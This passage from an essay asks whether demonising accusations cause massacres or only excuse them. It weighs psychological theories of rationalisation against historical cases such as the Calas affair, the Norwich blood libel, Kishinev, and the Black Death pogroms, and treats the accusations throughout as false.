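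These are almost exactly the questions that divide the two accounts, but nobody can observe what a man would have done without his debts. Schwitzgebel and Ellis also treat the tests only as signs of rationalisation, because someone with a strong motive may drop a conclusion if he can't find a plausible justification for it, and someone with a biased mind may come across a justification that would convince anybody. In their commentary on a later article about rationalisation by the Harvard psychologist Fiery Cushman, they point out that someone whose stated reason isn't his real one will simply look for another when we refute it.

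### Beliefs that follow the act

In rational action, a person starts with beliefs and desires and works out what to do. Cushman (2020), in *Rationalization is rational*, defines rationalisation as the reverse, in which someone acts and then makes up the beliefs and desires that would have justified the act. For example, a man shoots someone and concludes that the other man must have been a threat. Cushman asks why people then believe what they have made up, since doing so seems bound to add a second mistake to the first.

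Cushman answers that many of our acts come from instinct, habit and social norms rather than reasoning. Since evolution, experience and culture shaped these, we can learn something from our own acts. An infant who pulls back from a ledge by instinct has no belief about heights. If she concludes from her own behaviour that heights are dangerous, she is wrong about why she pulled back, but her new belief is true and will help her next time. Cushman calls this a useful fiction.

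Suppose a young man follows his friends to the lender's house and throws a stone because they do. He has no grudge and has never thought about the wells. On the way home he decides the lender must have deserved it, and the rumour now seems likely to him. When someone proposes another attack a month later, he has a reason of his own to join in. Neither the persuasion-first nor the motive-first account describes his first attack, because both the belief and the hatred came afterwards.

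Cushman's optimism is hard to share in such a case, because a man learns nothing about poison by watching his friends throw stones. In a commentary on the article, Jesse Graham says that whole groups rationalise this way, as when a nation at war decides that its enemies are evil and that God wants them destroyed. This belief may help the group hold together even though it is false.

Other commentators doubt that the effect is large or common. In one of Cushman's main examples, people who were tricked into thinking they had chosen one of two holiday destinations then liked it more, but by less than a tenth of a point on a six-point scale. Warren Tierney and Eric Uhlmann add that, in studies that follow people over time, attitudes predict later behaviour far better than behaviour predicts later attitudes. Cushman replies that the effects may be weak because experimenters deliberately induce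 arbitrary or unwise choices, so that any rationalisation will be an error. People probably also need to justify themselves more after an assault than after preferring Greece to Thailand, but these studies can't show that.

Audun Dahl and Talia Waltzer also checked one of Cushman's examples against the original research. Pregnant and nursing women in Fiji avoid certain seafood, much of it toxic, and Cushman wrote that most of them just follow a taboo. But when the researchers interviewed the mothers, most said they thought the food would harm their babies. Mercier's argument about bloodletting and vaccine refusal also discounts people's stated reasons. The Fijian case suggests that it is easy to think people would act the same way without a belief when the belief is why they act.

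In their own commentary, Altay and Mercier argue against Cushman that people rationalise mainly to protect their reputations, and note that people do it less when nobody is watching. Someone who gives a reason also commits himself to it, because he tells others that he shares their values and will keep acting on them, and they will think less of him if he doesn't. An excuse can therefore affect what a person does later, even if it had nothing to do with what he did at first. A farmer who tells his neighbours that he burned the lender's house to save the village from poisoners may have to join the next attack, even though he no longer owes anyone money.

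Several commentators objected that people also rationalise before they act, and Cushman agreed in his reply. Ellis and Schwitzgebel say that Dana might have handed back the money if she hadn't thought of an excuse. Dan Simon and Keith Holyoak cite evidence that people bend their view of the facts mostly before they decide, so that a slight preference for one option grows until that option seems obviously right. If this also happens with accusations, a farmer who slightly dislikes the lender could end up certain that the lender is a poisoner. His dislike would explain why he leaned towards the accusation, but his certainty might be what made him act.

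### The supply of reasons

The philosopher Daniel Williams (2022) argues in *The marketplace of rationalizations* that people can't simply choose a belief because it would be pleasant or useful. No amount of money, in his example, could make you believe that the moon is made of cheese. In his view, people can believe what suits them only if they can find reasons, even bad ones, that seem to show it is true. Williams conjectures that people have this limitation because they need to be able to defend their beliefs in argument.

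When many people want to believe the same thing, they don't each have to find the reasons themselves. Newspapers, broadcasters and amateur bloggers compete to supply reasons in return for money, attention or status. Demand rises when a critic or new evidence threatens the belief. Mercier also describes a market for justifications, which he thinks appears when people expect others to object to their actions. Suppliers present themselves as impartial, since people can't use a reason they know was invented to please them. They also benefit from discrediting anyone who might correct them. Williams's example is the American broadcaster Rush Limbaugh, who told his listeners that government, universities, science and the media were all deceitful.

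Much of Williams's evidence comes from American politics. Economists have found that the political slant of newspapers follows the views of their readers, and that two newspapers with the same owner are no more alike in slant than two chosen at random. When party supporters accepted that a claim favouring their party was false, they supported the party no less. Both findings suggest that people often want the conclusion before they hear the reasons. Williams says his argument is speculative and that partisan media probably also make their audiences more partisan. This evidence also concerns newspapers and party support, which are very different from attacking a neighbour.

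If people need reasons in order to believe, whoever supplies the reasons matters even if the wish to harm comes first. A farmer who would like to believe that the lender is a poisoner can't do so until someone gives him grounds for it. How much the supplier matters depends on how easily the farmer can find other grounds. If there are a dozen rumours about the lender, refuting one will do little good. If there is only one, and the farmer trusts the people who refute it, he may have to give up the belief. Mercier thinks people examine a justification only superficially when they have already made up their minds, which suggests that other grounds are usually easy to find. But a reason that satisfies the farmer may not satisfy his neighbours, whose help or silence he needs.

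People who spread an accusation may come to believe it. Williams (2024), in *Do popular delusions deserve a more positive reputation?*, discusses witchcraft accusations, which let people who want to harm someone recruit allies without damaging their own reputations. Williams accepts that some accusers are lying, but he cites a good deal of research suggesting that people tend to become convinced of what they argue for, perhaps because sincere people are more persuasive, or because people who collect arguments for others end up persuading themselves. He thinks this also happens in pogroms and genocides. If so, the leaders whom Voltaire called knaves may not stay cynical for long, and a leader's sincere belief in his accusations doesn't show that he believed them before he wanted the killing.

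The economist Edward Glaeser gave politicians a larger part in "The Political Economy of Hatred" (2005). In his model, politicians compete for votes with different policies, such as taxing the rich, that would help or hurt a minority. Voters who hate the minority turn against politicians whose policies would help it, so rivals whose policies would hurt it spend money on spreading stories about its crimes. These stories work by repetition, whether or not they are true. Politicians who want to redistribute wealth will therefore stir up hatred of rich minorities, while their opponents will stir up hatred of poor ones. Glaeser used the model to explain why hatred of black people grew in the American South, where the Populists had threatened wealthy conservatives with policies that would help the poor of both races.

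Voters in Glaeser's model accept these stories because checking them takes effort and a mistake does a single voter little harm. Someone who trades with members of the minority has more reason to find out the truth, so Glaeser expects hatred to decline where such trade increases. His voters need not hate the minority beforehand, because the model requires only a politician who wants to win. In Williams's market, the audience wants the belief before anyone supplies it. If Williams is right, demonising stories should appear where people are already hostile, whereas if Glaeser is right, they should appear where politicians stand to gain from them, even if there was little hostility before. Glaeser's historical examples illustrate his model but don't test it against Williams's. His model also explains persecution by governments, which voters can support at no risk to themselves, better than it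 explains mob violence.

### An illustration with invented numbers

A simple inequality shows how difficult it is to tell the two accounts apart. Suppose that a person attacks if

g + p·t > c + m(1 − j)

The left side contains the reasons to attack, where g is what he would gain, including the satisfaction of a grudge, p is the probability he gives the accusation, from 0 (sure it is false) to 1 (sure it is true), and t is the weight he would give the threat if it were real. The right side contains the reasons not to attack, where c is the risk of punishment, m is his moral objection, and j is the share of that objection that an excuse cancels. Suppose everyone has c = 1 and m = 8. Before they hear the story, p and j are both 0, so the right side is 9. The table shows what happens to four people.

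| Person | g | t | Without the story | With the story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0 | 5 < 9, stays at home | j = 0.75, so 5 > 3 and he attacks |
| B | 0 | 12 | 0 < 9, stays at home | p = 0.8, so 9.6 > 9 and he attacks |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 < 9, stays at home | Even if p = 1 and j = 1, 0 < 1 and he stays at home |
| D | 3 | 6 | 3 < 9, stays at home | p = 0.5 and j = 0.5, so 6 > 5 and he attacks |

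Person A has a grudge and will attack if he has an excuse that removes more than half of his moral reluctance, whether or not he believes the accusation. B has no grudge, but attacks because he is more than 75 per cent sure of a threat that he takes very seriously. C never attacks, whatever anyone tells him. D has a mild grudge and a moderate fear. He attacks, but would not have done so without the grudge, or if the story had only frightened him or only given him an excuse.

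It is true of A, B and D that there would have been no attack without the rumour. But A fits the motive-first account, B fits the persuasion-first account, and D fits neither in its simple form. So we can't tell which account is right just by showing that the rumour was necessary.

The inequality treats g as fixed, although A may have got his grudge from an older story. It leaves out how a grudge can make an accusation easier to believe, and how the risk c would fall as more people joined in. It also has B feel the full moral cost of attacking a man he thinks is killing children, which is odd. If his belief cancels the moral cost in proportion to its strength, so that j = p, he attacks once p is above 0.45 rather than 0.75. A demonising story then gives someone who already fears the threat both a reason and an excuse to attack, even if he isn't very sure the story is true.

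Other changes would stop some attackers but not others. Cancelling all debts and settling all grudges would keep A and D at home but not B. Convincing everyone that the wells were clean would keep B and D at home, but A would still attack if he could find another equally good excuse.

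## Case histories of rumours, riots and trials

Royal judges exonerated Jean Calas in 1765, the year of the student's letter about absurdity and injustice. Calas was a Protestant cloth merchant whom a court in Toulouse had put to death in 1762. Voltaire had campaigned to clear him since that year and blamed the execution on religious fanaticism, so the affair is a fair first test of the maxim later credited to Voltaire.

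### The Calas affair

Late on 13 October 1761, Calas's son Pierre and a dinner guest found Pierre's elder brother, Marc-Antoine, dead in the family's shop. Their cries drew a crowd. According to Voltaire's *Treatise on Tolerance* (1763), someone shouted that the father had hanged his son, and others added that Marc-Antoine had been about to become a Catholic. Voltaire says the whole town was soon sure that Protestant parents had a religious duty to kill a child who wanted to convert.

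Voltaire wasn't there, but the trial papers confirm how quickly the story reached the magistrate in charge, David de Beaudrigue. *Calas, du procès à l'Affaire* (Thouzet, Douillard and Gaste, 1998) prints his first interrogation of the father, held that same night. Beaudrigue asked whether Calas had tormented his son for fear that he would turn Catholic, and whether the family had plotted to get rid of him. The next day the prosecutor drew up questions for witnesses, including whether they had heard Marc-Antoine cry out that someone was strangling him. Priests then read similar questions from their pulpits, threatened to excommunicate anyone who kept silent, and invited hearsay. Eighty-seven people testified, but none gave decisive evidence. In November the city buried Marc-Antoine as a Catholic, although neither a priest nor the family's Catholic servant could confirm that he had converted.

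The judges had some grounds for suspicion. Calas first said that the family had found the body lying in the shop, and two days later that they had found it hanging. He explained that he had wanted to protect the family's honour. This is believable, because suicide was a crime and officers dragged a convicted suicide's corpse face down through the streets. But de Beaudrigue tried to re-enact the hanging and couldn't, and according to the history blog Rodama (2019) there was still dust on top of the doors that had supposedly held the bar and rope. By the time of the re-enactment, Thouzet and colleagues note, the guards had been moving the exhibits about for fun. In March 1762 eight of the thirteen judges of the parlement, the high court of Toulouse, voted for death. Interrogated before the torture, Calas said that since he was innocent he had no accomplices. He gave the same answer under torture,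 and the executioner broke him on the wheel.

The historian Benoît Garnot, whose work Rodama summarises, thinks the judges sincerely believed in the crime. The law required a confession, two eyewitnesses or incontrovertible physical evidence. The judges had none of these, but high courts had got into the habit of convicting people because the judges believed they were guilty. The judges thought they were the ones fighting fanatics. If Garnot is right, the accusation wasn't a pretext, and we need to explain why it convinced the judges so easily.

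The historian David Bien thought wartime fear was the explanation. In *The Calas Affair* (1960) he argued that Toulouse had largely stopped worrying about its Protestants, but that the Seven Years' War, in which France was doing badly against Protestant Britain and Prussia, revived the old suspicion that they would rise up and help the enemy. Laborie (2023), in *Religious Persecution in Eighteenth-Century France*, reports that the city had only about 200 Protestants among some 50,000 Catholics, and summarises Bien's view that the case was a murder trial in which the family's religion made matters worse. In *Religious Persecution in the French Enlightenment* (1961), Bien made the more general claim that the last Huguenot victims died for the sake of the state, not theology.

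His best evidence is a panic at Caussade, a small town north of Toulouse, a month before Marc-Antoine died. According to Rodama's account of Bien's book, a patrol looking for highwaymen arrested a Protestant pastor, François Rochette. The local priest warned that Protestants might gather at the next day's market, and the town rang the alarm and called out the militia. Three Protestant brothers named Grenier set out for the town with a sword and two hunting rifles between them, and a patrol chased them down with dogs. Catholic witnesses first reported two hundred attackers and later nine. Perhaps 1,500 men were soon defending Caussade, though nobody was attacking it, and one guard fired on armed Catholic peasants. The high court in Toulouse took this for a conspiracy to seize the south-west. It had Rochette and the Greniers executed on 19 February 1762, eighteen days before it sentenced Calas.

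The timing fits Bien's argument, but he may have overstated the earlier calm. Laborie cites lists kept by Dutch Protestants that suggest courts were sending more Huguenots to the galleys in the 1750s than before. Toulouse was also preparing to celebrate the two-hundredth anniversary of its 1562 massacre of Protestants, and Voltaire thought this did more than anything else to doom Calas.

In either case hostility came before the accusation, as the motive-first account requires. But it was hostility to Protestants in general, and the city had let Calas trade there for forty years. Much of it was also fear of a rising that never happened, a false story that had frightened the magistrates before they heard the one about Calas. In terms of the causal orders set out earlier, war looks like a shock that contributed to both the rumour and the execution, and the two false stories seem to have increased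 the hostility.

Voltaire himself seems to have believed the accusation at first. When visitors told him about the trial in March 1762, he joked in a letter that Catholics weren't worth much but Huguenots were worse. He changed his mind after talking to a Protestant merchant and meeting Calas's youngest son. He had believed the story because it fitted what he already thought of religious zealots, though he had no wish to see anyone broken on the wheel.

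### Norwich

The Norwich case that Mercier discusses is the first known medieval instance of the blood libel, the accusation that Jews kill Christian children for their rituals. Mercier is interested in the accusers' reasoning, but hardly anyone in the town listened to them at first. According to *The Origins of Blood Libel*, The Nation's review of a book by the historian E. M. Rose, England was in a civil war and corpses often turned up. The peasant who came across the body of the boy, William, in March 1144 avoided it and got on with his chores. William's mother blamed the Jews at once, and a priest sought to have them tried by ordeal, but the sheriff protected them and the townspeople forgot about the boy.

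Five years later a knight named Simon de Novers killed a Jewish moneylender whom he couldn't repay. The knight's bishop defended him before King Stephen by alleging that the moneylender had led the murder of William. The king adjourned the trial and de Novers went free. According to Rose, the clergy moved William's remains into the cathedral and promoted him as a saint only after this.

This case fits the motive-first account very well. De Novers killed his creditor, and someone else told the demonising story afterwards to help him escape punishment. Later accusers used the story for their own ends. At Gloucester, nobles used it to extort money from Jews who had lent to them. At Blois, in 1171, Count Thibault burned about thirty Jews although no child was missing. Rose thinks he wanted to silence gossip about his affair with a Jewish woman and to show his independence of the king.

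In Ivry's interview *Why the Blood Libel Won't Die*, Rose called the blood libel "a pretext for something else", and also said that people believe a lie if they hear it often enough. Both can be true, because the people who used the accusation in the twelfth century were not the people who heard it later. At Lincoln in 1255 the authorities arrested more than ninety Jews and hanged eighteen after someone found a boy's body in a well. By then the story was a century old, and many who believed it had no debts to escape. The reviewer in The Nation thinks that Rose neglects these later believers, who knew the Gospel account of Christ's death and recognised the same crime in the new story. They could have believed it for that reason without first wishing to harm the Jews of Lincoln.

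Almost everything we know about William comes from Thomas of Monmouth, a monk who reached Norwich several years after the death and wrote to prove that the boy was a saint. His account of the murder is worthless as evidence about the Jews but better as evidence about his neighbours, because he keeps answering people who doubted the story, and he had no reason to invent them. There is no record of a pogrom in Norwich at the time.

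### Kishinev

In Kishinev, the capital of the Russian province of Bessarabia, the accusation and the massacre came close together. On Easter Sunday, 19 April 1903, gangs of youths began attacking Jewish homes and shops. The rioting lasted about two days and killed 49 people, more than died in all the 200 or so pogroms of 1881 and 1882, according to *In the City of Killing*, a review in the Jewish Review of Books of Steven Zipperstein's history of the pogrom. Rioters also raped many women and injured hundreds of people. The local police did not intervene, and the violence stopped only when troops began to patrol and make arrests.

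Pavel Krushevan, a local journalist, had been publishing attacks on Jews in his newspaper, *Bessarabets*. That spring someone murdered a Christian boy in the nearby town of Dubossary, and Krushevan's circle, which included a building contractor, a magistrate and a doctor, spread the story that Jews had killed him for their rituals. They handed out leaflets in taverns and cafés, and later they distributed axes and iron bars.

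The Russian press argued that spring about much the same question that Voltaire's maxim and Mercier's reversal raise. *Sankt-Peterburgskie Vedomosti* blamed *Bessarabets* for stirring up Christians who had lived peacefully beside Jews for many years. The liberal journal *Vestnik Evropy* thought this was too simple an explanation. It argued that pogroms broke out when the government tightened restrictions on Jews, and that the fuss about particular newspapers hid deeper causes.

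Neither hostility to Jews nor the accusation against them is enough to explain the massacre. Hostility was common across the empire, so it can't explain why the massacre happened in Kishinev, which had stayed quiet in the early 1880s. The accusation was much older than the massacre, and many Easters had passed without bloodshed. In 1903 the city had a group of men who supplied both a story and weapons, and a police force that would not stop them. Prince Urusov, who took over as governor afterwards, thought the police resented Jews partly because officers had to enforce many unworkable laws against them. Because all this was present at once, nobody can say how many of the rioters the newspaper had persuaded and how many had been waiting for a chance.

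The first version of *The Protocols of the Elders of Zion*, a forged record of a Jewish plot to rule the world, appeared in Krushevan's newspaper only in the months after the massacre. In Stanford News' *Stanford scholar illuminates how 1903 Kishinev pogrom happened*, Zipperstein said that Krushevan probably wrote it, or helped to. People on the other side also believed a forgery, a letter that seemed to prove that the interior minister, Vyacheslav Plehve, had told the governor not to obstruct the rioters. It convinced much of the world that the government had planned the pogrom.

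### A decree nobody had seen

According to a second rumour in Kishinev that Easter, the authorities had permitted several days of violence against Jews. Some peasants came into the city because they believed it. The same idea had circulated much more widely in 1881.

Revolutionaries assassinated Tsar Alexander II in March 1881, and one of the conspirators, Gessia Gelfman, was Jewish. The first pogrom began in April at Elizavetgrad, in what is now Ukraine. Many people in the region had heard that the new tsar had issued a decree ordering them to beat the Jews for murdering his father. In one version he was touring the villages in disguise and handing out money for the purpose. Nobody could produce the decree, and people explained this by saying that the Jews had bribed officials to hide it. When troops broke up a riot, people said that the Jews had bribed the troops.

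The rumour contained an accusation, but its main effect was to make people believe that attacks were lawful, or even compulsory. In the village of Cheriko a local official tried to talk the peasants out of a pogrom. They asked him for a written guarantee that nobody would punish them for disobeying the tsar. He gave them one, but they still wrecked six Jewish homes as a precaution. Elsewhere peasants who liked their Jewish neighbours did only token damage, or lent them wagons to move their valuables before the next day's destruction. Workers at one factory told its Jewish owner that they were happy with him, but would have to attack unless he signed a statement taking responsibility.

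These peasants are hard to fit into the motive-first account, since people who want to rob or hurt a man don't help him save his furniture. They are closer to the people Voltaire's student described, who do wrong because they believe someone entitled to command them has ordered it. In terms of the earlier inequality, the rumour reduced the risk of punishment for attacking, and people in Cheriko thought they now risked punishment by staying at home.

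Most rioters probably had stronger feelings. Many Christians in the region saw Jews as exploiters and unfair competitors, and the rumoured decree offered them what they wanted. Some may not have believed in it. The historian Daniel Field showed that Russian peasants had long excused illegal acts by claiming a simple-minded devotion to the tsar, and that officials often accepted the excuse because it saved them from punishing whole villages. When the rioters of 1881 told the courts that a false rumour had misled them, they were using the most useful defence they had. The wagons are better evidence of belief than the confessions, because the people who lent them were not trying to persuade a judge.

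The rumour also seems to have affected whom people attacked. Peasants were saying that spring that landlords had killed the tsar to prevent a new division of the land, and some talked of beating the landlords once they had finished with the Jews. Officials seriously feared this, but almost all the people attacked were Jews. The government had subjected Jews to special laws and expulsions for years, so a decree against them sounded like something a tsar might issue. Officials sometimes convinced people before any violence began that there was no decree, which suggests that for some people the belief mattered.

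### Rumours in the course of a riot

In *The Deadly Ethnic Riot*, Donald Horowitz compared about 150 riots in some fifty countries, and also looked at tense episodes that didn't become riots. He found that there is usually a lull of hours or days between the provoking event and the killing, during which rumours multiply. He thought that people riot when they have an old hostility, an event angers them, they feel justified in killing, and they expect little risk. Rumours supply the justification and may add to the anger, but on his account the hostility is already there.

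Either of our accounts could fit the lull. People may spend it becoming convinced that the enemy is coming, or finding out who else is ready, which is the coordination that Petersen and colleagues took from Horowitz. His comparison of so many riots makes it unlikely that the rumours are incidental, but it is weaker evidence of what the rumours do, because people would repeat the same stories whether they were persuading one another or assembling.

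On 21 May 1946 a riot broke out in Kunmadaras, a Hungarian village. *The Lost Deportations and the Lost People of Kunmadaras* (Apor, 2013) reconstructs it from the trial that followed. Prices were soaring, and the Communist press was campaigning against black-marketeers, whom its posters drew with stereotypically Jewish features. Villagers resented the Jews who had come back from deportation, because they seemed to eat white bread while everyone else went hungry. In the market that morning, an egg merchant named Klein offered 100 million pengős for eggs that usually cost 30 million. Women who feared he would buy all the eggs began to hit him. The crowd then attacked other Jews in the market and in their homes, and killed three people.

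During the day people said that Jews had been collecting Christian children and making them into sausages. Apor concludes that this story legitimised the pogrom but did not cause it. Violence had already broken out over the price of eggs, and he interprets the story as a hungry village's way of picturing people who had meat. One defendant, asked whether he believed that Jews killed children, answered, "Yes and no."

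Another defendant's account casts doubt on part of this. He was away from home when people from the village told him about the children, and his own five, the eldest aged nine, were alone in the house. He said he "totally lost" his mind, and he joined in beating a man near the military airport. He was on trial and had a motive to say so. But if he was telling the truth, the rumour brought a frightened father into a riot that other people had started for other reasons. A rumour that doesn't start the violence can still add attackers, and so perhaps deaths.

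In *Rumors, Race and Riots* (1975), a study of racial violence in the United States, Terry Ann Knopf asked whether rumours cause riots, riots cause rumours, or a single underlying process causes both. She found that the same few themes recurred across times and places, and that what people repeated depended on their race. In Detroit in 1943, for instance, black residents heard that white men had thrown a black woman and her baby off a bridge, while white residents heard that black men had raped a white woman there. If rumours were the independent cause, we might expect them to vary more. Knopf favoured the third explanation, in which racial hostility produces both the riots and the rumours, and the rumours intensify the hostility by attaching it to a particular event.

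Kunmadaras fits Knopf's answer fairly well, since hunger and resentment lay behind both the beatings and the tale of the sausages. But the answer is hard to disprove, because every riot involves a "process" that includes hostility, rumours and violence. We still can't tell how many people would have died if nobody had told the story.

### Orléans, where nobody died

In May 1969 girls and young women in the French city of Orléans began telling one another that certain fashionable dress shops drugged customers in the fitting rooms and sold them into prostitution abroad. Nearly all the shopkeepers they named were Jewish. No woman was missing, but by the end of the month much of the city had heard the story, and on Saturday 31 May hostile crowds gathered outside the shops. Some people said, as others had in 1881, that the police and the newspapers were silent because the Jews had paid them. In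 June the newspapers and local associations denounced the story as antisemitic, and it soon faded without anyone having been killed.

The sociologist Edgar Morin, who took a team to Orléans that summer and published *La Rumeur d'Orléans* the same year, traced the story to unease about young women's new freedom. He thought the old image of the Jew gave people someone to blame for it. He did not find that people in the city had already wanted to attack its shopkeepers.

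Orléans is a problem for the view that a demonising story is enough by itself to cause violence. The accusation was as ugly as the one at Kishinev and much easier to believe, and many people did believe it, at least in Mercier's reflective sense. Yet hardly any behaved as if women lay drugged in a cellar a few yards away. The gathering outside the shops gave anyone who wanted violence a chance to find allies, but no violence followed. Mercier could say that the wish to harm was missing. But there was also no rumour of official permission and no party of men with iron bars, and the newspapers answered the story within days. We can't tell from this case alone which of these factors explains the lack of violence.

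The Orléans rumour is useful mainly because the literature has so few cases of rumours that faded without a massacre. Historians write about Kishinev because people died there, whereas a rumour that fades leaves few records. Orléans became famous because a sociologist arrived while it could still be studied. Both a story and a grudge precede nearly every massacre, so studying only massacres cannot show how often either one leads to violence.

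The surviving records come largely from people with something to defend. Count Kutaisov, whose reports are a main source for 1881, criticised the officials who had failed to stop the pogroms, but he also thought that Jews were natural exploiters and had helped to provoke the rioters. The priest who started the alarm at Caussade later supplied accounts of bloody battles that don't appear in the court's investigation. Accounts also differ on the mood of the crowd at the execution of Rochette and the Greniers. Thouzet and colleagues say that spectators jeered at the men on their way there, whereas a Protestant writer quoted by Rodama said that the spectators went home silent and dismayed.

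Better records wouldn't solve the problem of older accusations. Zipperstein traces the rumour behind Kishinev to stories that had circulated since the twelfth or thirteenth century, so a rioter's hatred could predate the murder at Dubossary and still come from the same accusation. Historians can date a rumour to within a few days, and sometimes an hour, but they can seldom find out what the people who heard it had been told as children.

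## Comparisons across towns and years

Historians tend to study massacres, so economists and sociologists have tried to correct for this by also counting the towns where none took place. The charge that Jews had poisoned the wells during the Black Death suits this method because, within about two years, it reached hundreds of towns that differed in wealth, government and past treatment of Jews.

### The poisoning charge of 1348

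The plague reached Sicily in October 1347 and killed between 30 and 50 per cent of Europeans over the next few years. It arrived in Toulon, on the south coast of France, the following spring. Johnson and Koyama (2019), in *The Shock of the Black Death*, describe how, on the night of Palm Sunday, 12 April 1348, townsmen stormed the street where most of Toulon's Jews lived. They killed forty people and looted the houses. This was one of the first massacres of the plague years, five months before the confessions that made the poisoning charge famous. In September officials at the castle of Chillon, on Lake Geneva, tortured Jews until they admitted to poisoning wells. Letters warned other towns, and the rumour spread along the Rhine.

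People in Narbonne accused beggars, rather than Jews, of poisoning the wells, according to *Negative shocks and mass persecutions* (Jedwab, Johnson and Koyama, 2019). The fear of poison seems to have sent people looking for a culprit, and they probably chose people they already distrusted.

In the month of the Chillon confessions, Pope Clement VI wrote in a bull, a formal papal letter, that the Jews could not be causing the plague, because it was killing them too and was also killing peoples who had never lived beside Jews. The death toll supports him. In Marseille, about 50 per cent of the Jews died, compared with 55 per cent of the whole city. But Jedwab and colleagues counted 58 persecutions in their main sample, and 42 of them came after the bull.

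The bull is a poor test of whether refuting an accusation stops violence, because most townspeople probably never heard what the pope wrote. Those who did had reason to discount it, since many thought the French king controlled him, and the lower clergy were often more hostile to Jews than he was.

People in Strasbourg had all heard the charge of well-poisoning, but they disagreed about it. The patrician-run council wanted to protect the Jews, whose loans and trade were useful to the city, and argued against killing them on hearsay. According to Jacob Twinger von Königshofen, a Strasbourg priest who wrote some decades later, the council's envoys told a regional meeting that they knew no evil of their Jews, and the others asked why, in that case, Strasbourg had closed its wells and put away the buckets. In February 1349 the council's opponents overthrew it. Within days, before the plague had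 reached the city, the new council burned the Jews, about two thousand people by Königshofen's count, cancelled all debts owed to them and shared out their cash among the artisans.

The motive-first account explains these divisions well. Patricians who gained from the Jews' presence doubted the accusation, while guild members who saw Jews as competitors accepted it. But a city doesn't give up its well water just to have an excuse for persecution. Either the council thought the charge might be true, or it knew that many townspeople thought so and wanted to calm them.

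The historian Samuel Cohn points out that Strasbourg's elite formally sentenced the city's Jews to death, and he rejects the view that a mob overwhelmed helpless magistrates. Councils, mayors and nobles from sixteen places, including Basel, Bern and Mainz, also supplied supposed proof of guilt from their own courts. If he is right, an ordinary citizen who believed the charge was relying on the people who should have known whether it was true, as open vigilance would lead him to do.

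### Which towns killed their Jews

Jedwab and colleagues compared 124 towns in western Europe that had a Jewish community when the plague arrived and for which historians have estimated the death toll. They counted a town as persecuting if it killed or expelled Jews between 1347 and 1352, and 58 did. Persecution was less likely where more people died, the opposite of what we might expect if townspeople killed Jews because they thought Jews were poisoning them. Each extra percentage point of mortality went with a fall of 0.9 points in the chance of persecution, so a town that lost 60 per cent of its people was about 36 points less likely to persecute than one that lost 20 per cent. The relation is not a straight line, since the chance rose to about 80 per cent in towns that lost around a sixth of their people and fell at higher mortality.

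The share of a town's people who died in the Black Death seems to have been largely a matter of chance. Venice lost 60 per cent of its people and Milan 15 per cent, and neither a town's size nor its trade links predicted its losses. Before 1347, towns that would later suffer badly had persecuted Jews about as often as other towns.

Their explanation is that townspeople blamed Jews more as more people died, but also needed them more, because trade and credit had collapsed. Yet it is hard to see why anyone who was sure that his neighbours had poisoned half the town would spare them for the sake of trade or credit. If the explanation is right, the people who protected the Jews probably did not believe the charge, or at least not in a way that guided their actions.

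Another explanation is that people in the worst-hit towns saw Jews dying too and stopped believing the story. Jedwab and colleagues reject this because the pope's bull had little influence and because people who have settled on a culprit tend to resist contrary evidence. The first reason is weak, since townspeople could see that Jews were dying without reading the bull. If some townspeople did change their minds, the belief mattered a great deal.

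The timing of the rumour complicates the result further. The plague was deadliest where it struck early, and those towns had often buried their dead before anyone confessed at Chillon. They may have persecuted less partly because they had not yet heard the rumour, and not only out of economic prudence. On the published figures, the month in which the plague reached a town accounts for 23 per cent of the variation in whether towns persecuted, and the death toll for only 12 per cent. When Jedwab and colleagues separated towns infected before and after September 1348 and added distance from Chillon, the Rhine and the towns that received letters, the effect of mortality shrank by between a fifth and almost a half, but did not disappear.

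They also looked for features that changed the effect of mortality. From their estimates, we can roughly calculate how much more likely some towns were to persecute than the rest of the sample, at three levels of mortality. "Near" means among the closest tenth.

| Towns | 20% of people died | 40% died | 60% died |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near the first towns warned by letter | 1 point more | 35 points more | 69 points more |
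| Near a ritual murder accusation of the 13th century | 1 point less | 31 points more | 63 points more |
| With Jewish moneylenders | 44 points more | 28 points more | 12 points more |

The margins of error are wide, especially in the first two rows, but heavy mortality did not protect Jews in towns near an accusation, old or new. The persuasion-first account predicts this result, though the two rows are hard to separate because the letters went to a region with a long history of violence, including the Crusaders' massacres of Jews along the Rhine in 1096.

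The third row conflicts with Jedwab and colleagues' conclusion that persecution was less likely where Jews had an important economic role. In towns with Jewish moneylenders, the risk did fall faster as mortality rose, but it started so much higher that these towns were more dangerous at any ordinary level of mortality. Part of the difference may come from the records, since longer encyclopaedia entries are more likely to mention both moneylending and a massacre.

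The time of year when the plague arrived also mattered, and here too either belief or debt might explain why. High mortality gave Jews no protection when the plague arrived in April, May or October, but more than usual when it arrived in December, February or March. Jedwab and colleagues point out that Easter services dwelt on the supposed guilt of the Jews for Christ's death, while Christians spent Advent and Lent in penance. They also note that farmers borrowed from Jewish lenders in April and May to buy seed and food, and had to repay around October. Neither explanation fits every month, since October has no feast that would explain the result, and January, when high mortality also gave no protection, has Christmastide but no particular debts.

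These comparisons don't show what the killers thought. Jedwab and colleagues say that no data exist on how antisemitic each town was, and that they observe only actions. They treat nearness to an old accusation as a sign that people were ready to believe a new one, but it could equally be a sign that people were ready to kill.

### Who could have stopped it

Finley and Koyama (2018), in *Plague, Politics, and Pogroms*, studied 340 Jewish communities in the Holy Roman Empire, the loose union of princes, bishops and cities that covered most of German-speaking Europe. Because all but 37 communities suffered some violence or expulsion, they scored the severity of persecution from 1, for communities left alone by their neighbours, to 5, for those their neighbours wiped out. Communities in self-governing imperial cities scored about 0.8 higher than those under the emperor or a territorial prince.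 Those at the seat of a bishop or archbishop scored between 1.1 and 1.2 higher, more than a quarter of the scale's range.

Their explanation is that the emperor, Charles IV, protected Jews to tax their moneylending, and that nobody had much reason to pay for protection where other rulers disputed his right to the money. He defended Jews in Bohemia, which he ruled directly. In Trier he granted the archbishop the property of the city's Jews if they were massacred, and a massacre followed. He gave the council of Nuremberg a letter excusing it in advance for any harm to the Jews there.

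Königshofen had a simpler theory: "Had the Jews been poor, they would not have been burned." Finley and Koyama tested this by checking whether violence was worse in communities with a synagogue, bathhouse, ghetto or cemetery, assuming that richer communities had more of these. Only cemeteries were linked to worse violence, and only weakly. Persecution was harsher along trade routes and in wine country, where Jews were probably better off. Many Jews kept their wealth in forms that were easy to move and hide, so buildings may be a poor measure of it.

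Cities and bishops' seats also differed from other places in ways the study could only partly control for, such as being closer to trade routes. Even if political authority mattered as much as the study concludes, it explains how far the violence went, not why anyone wanted it. In terms of the earlier inequality, a letter like Nuremberg's lowered the risk of punishment, as the tsar's imaginary decree did in 1881. It would have done so for believers, debtors and looters alike.

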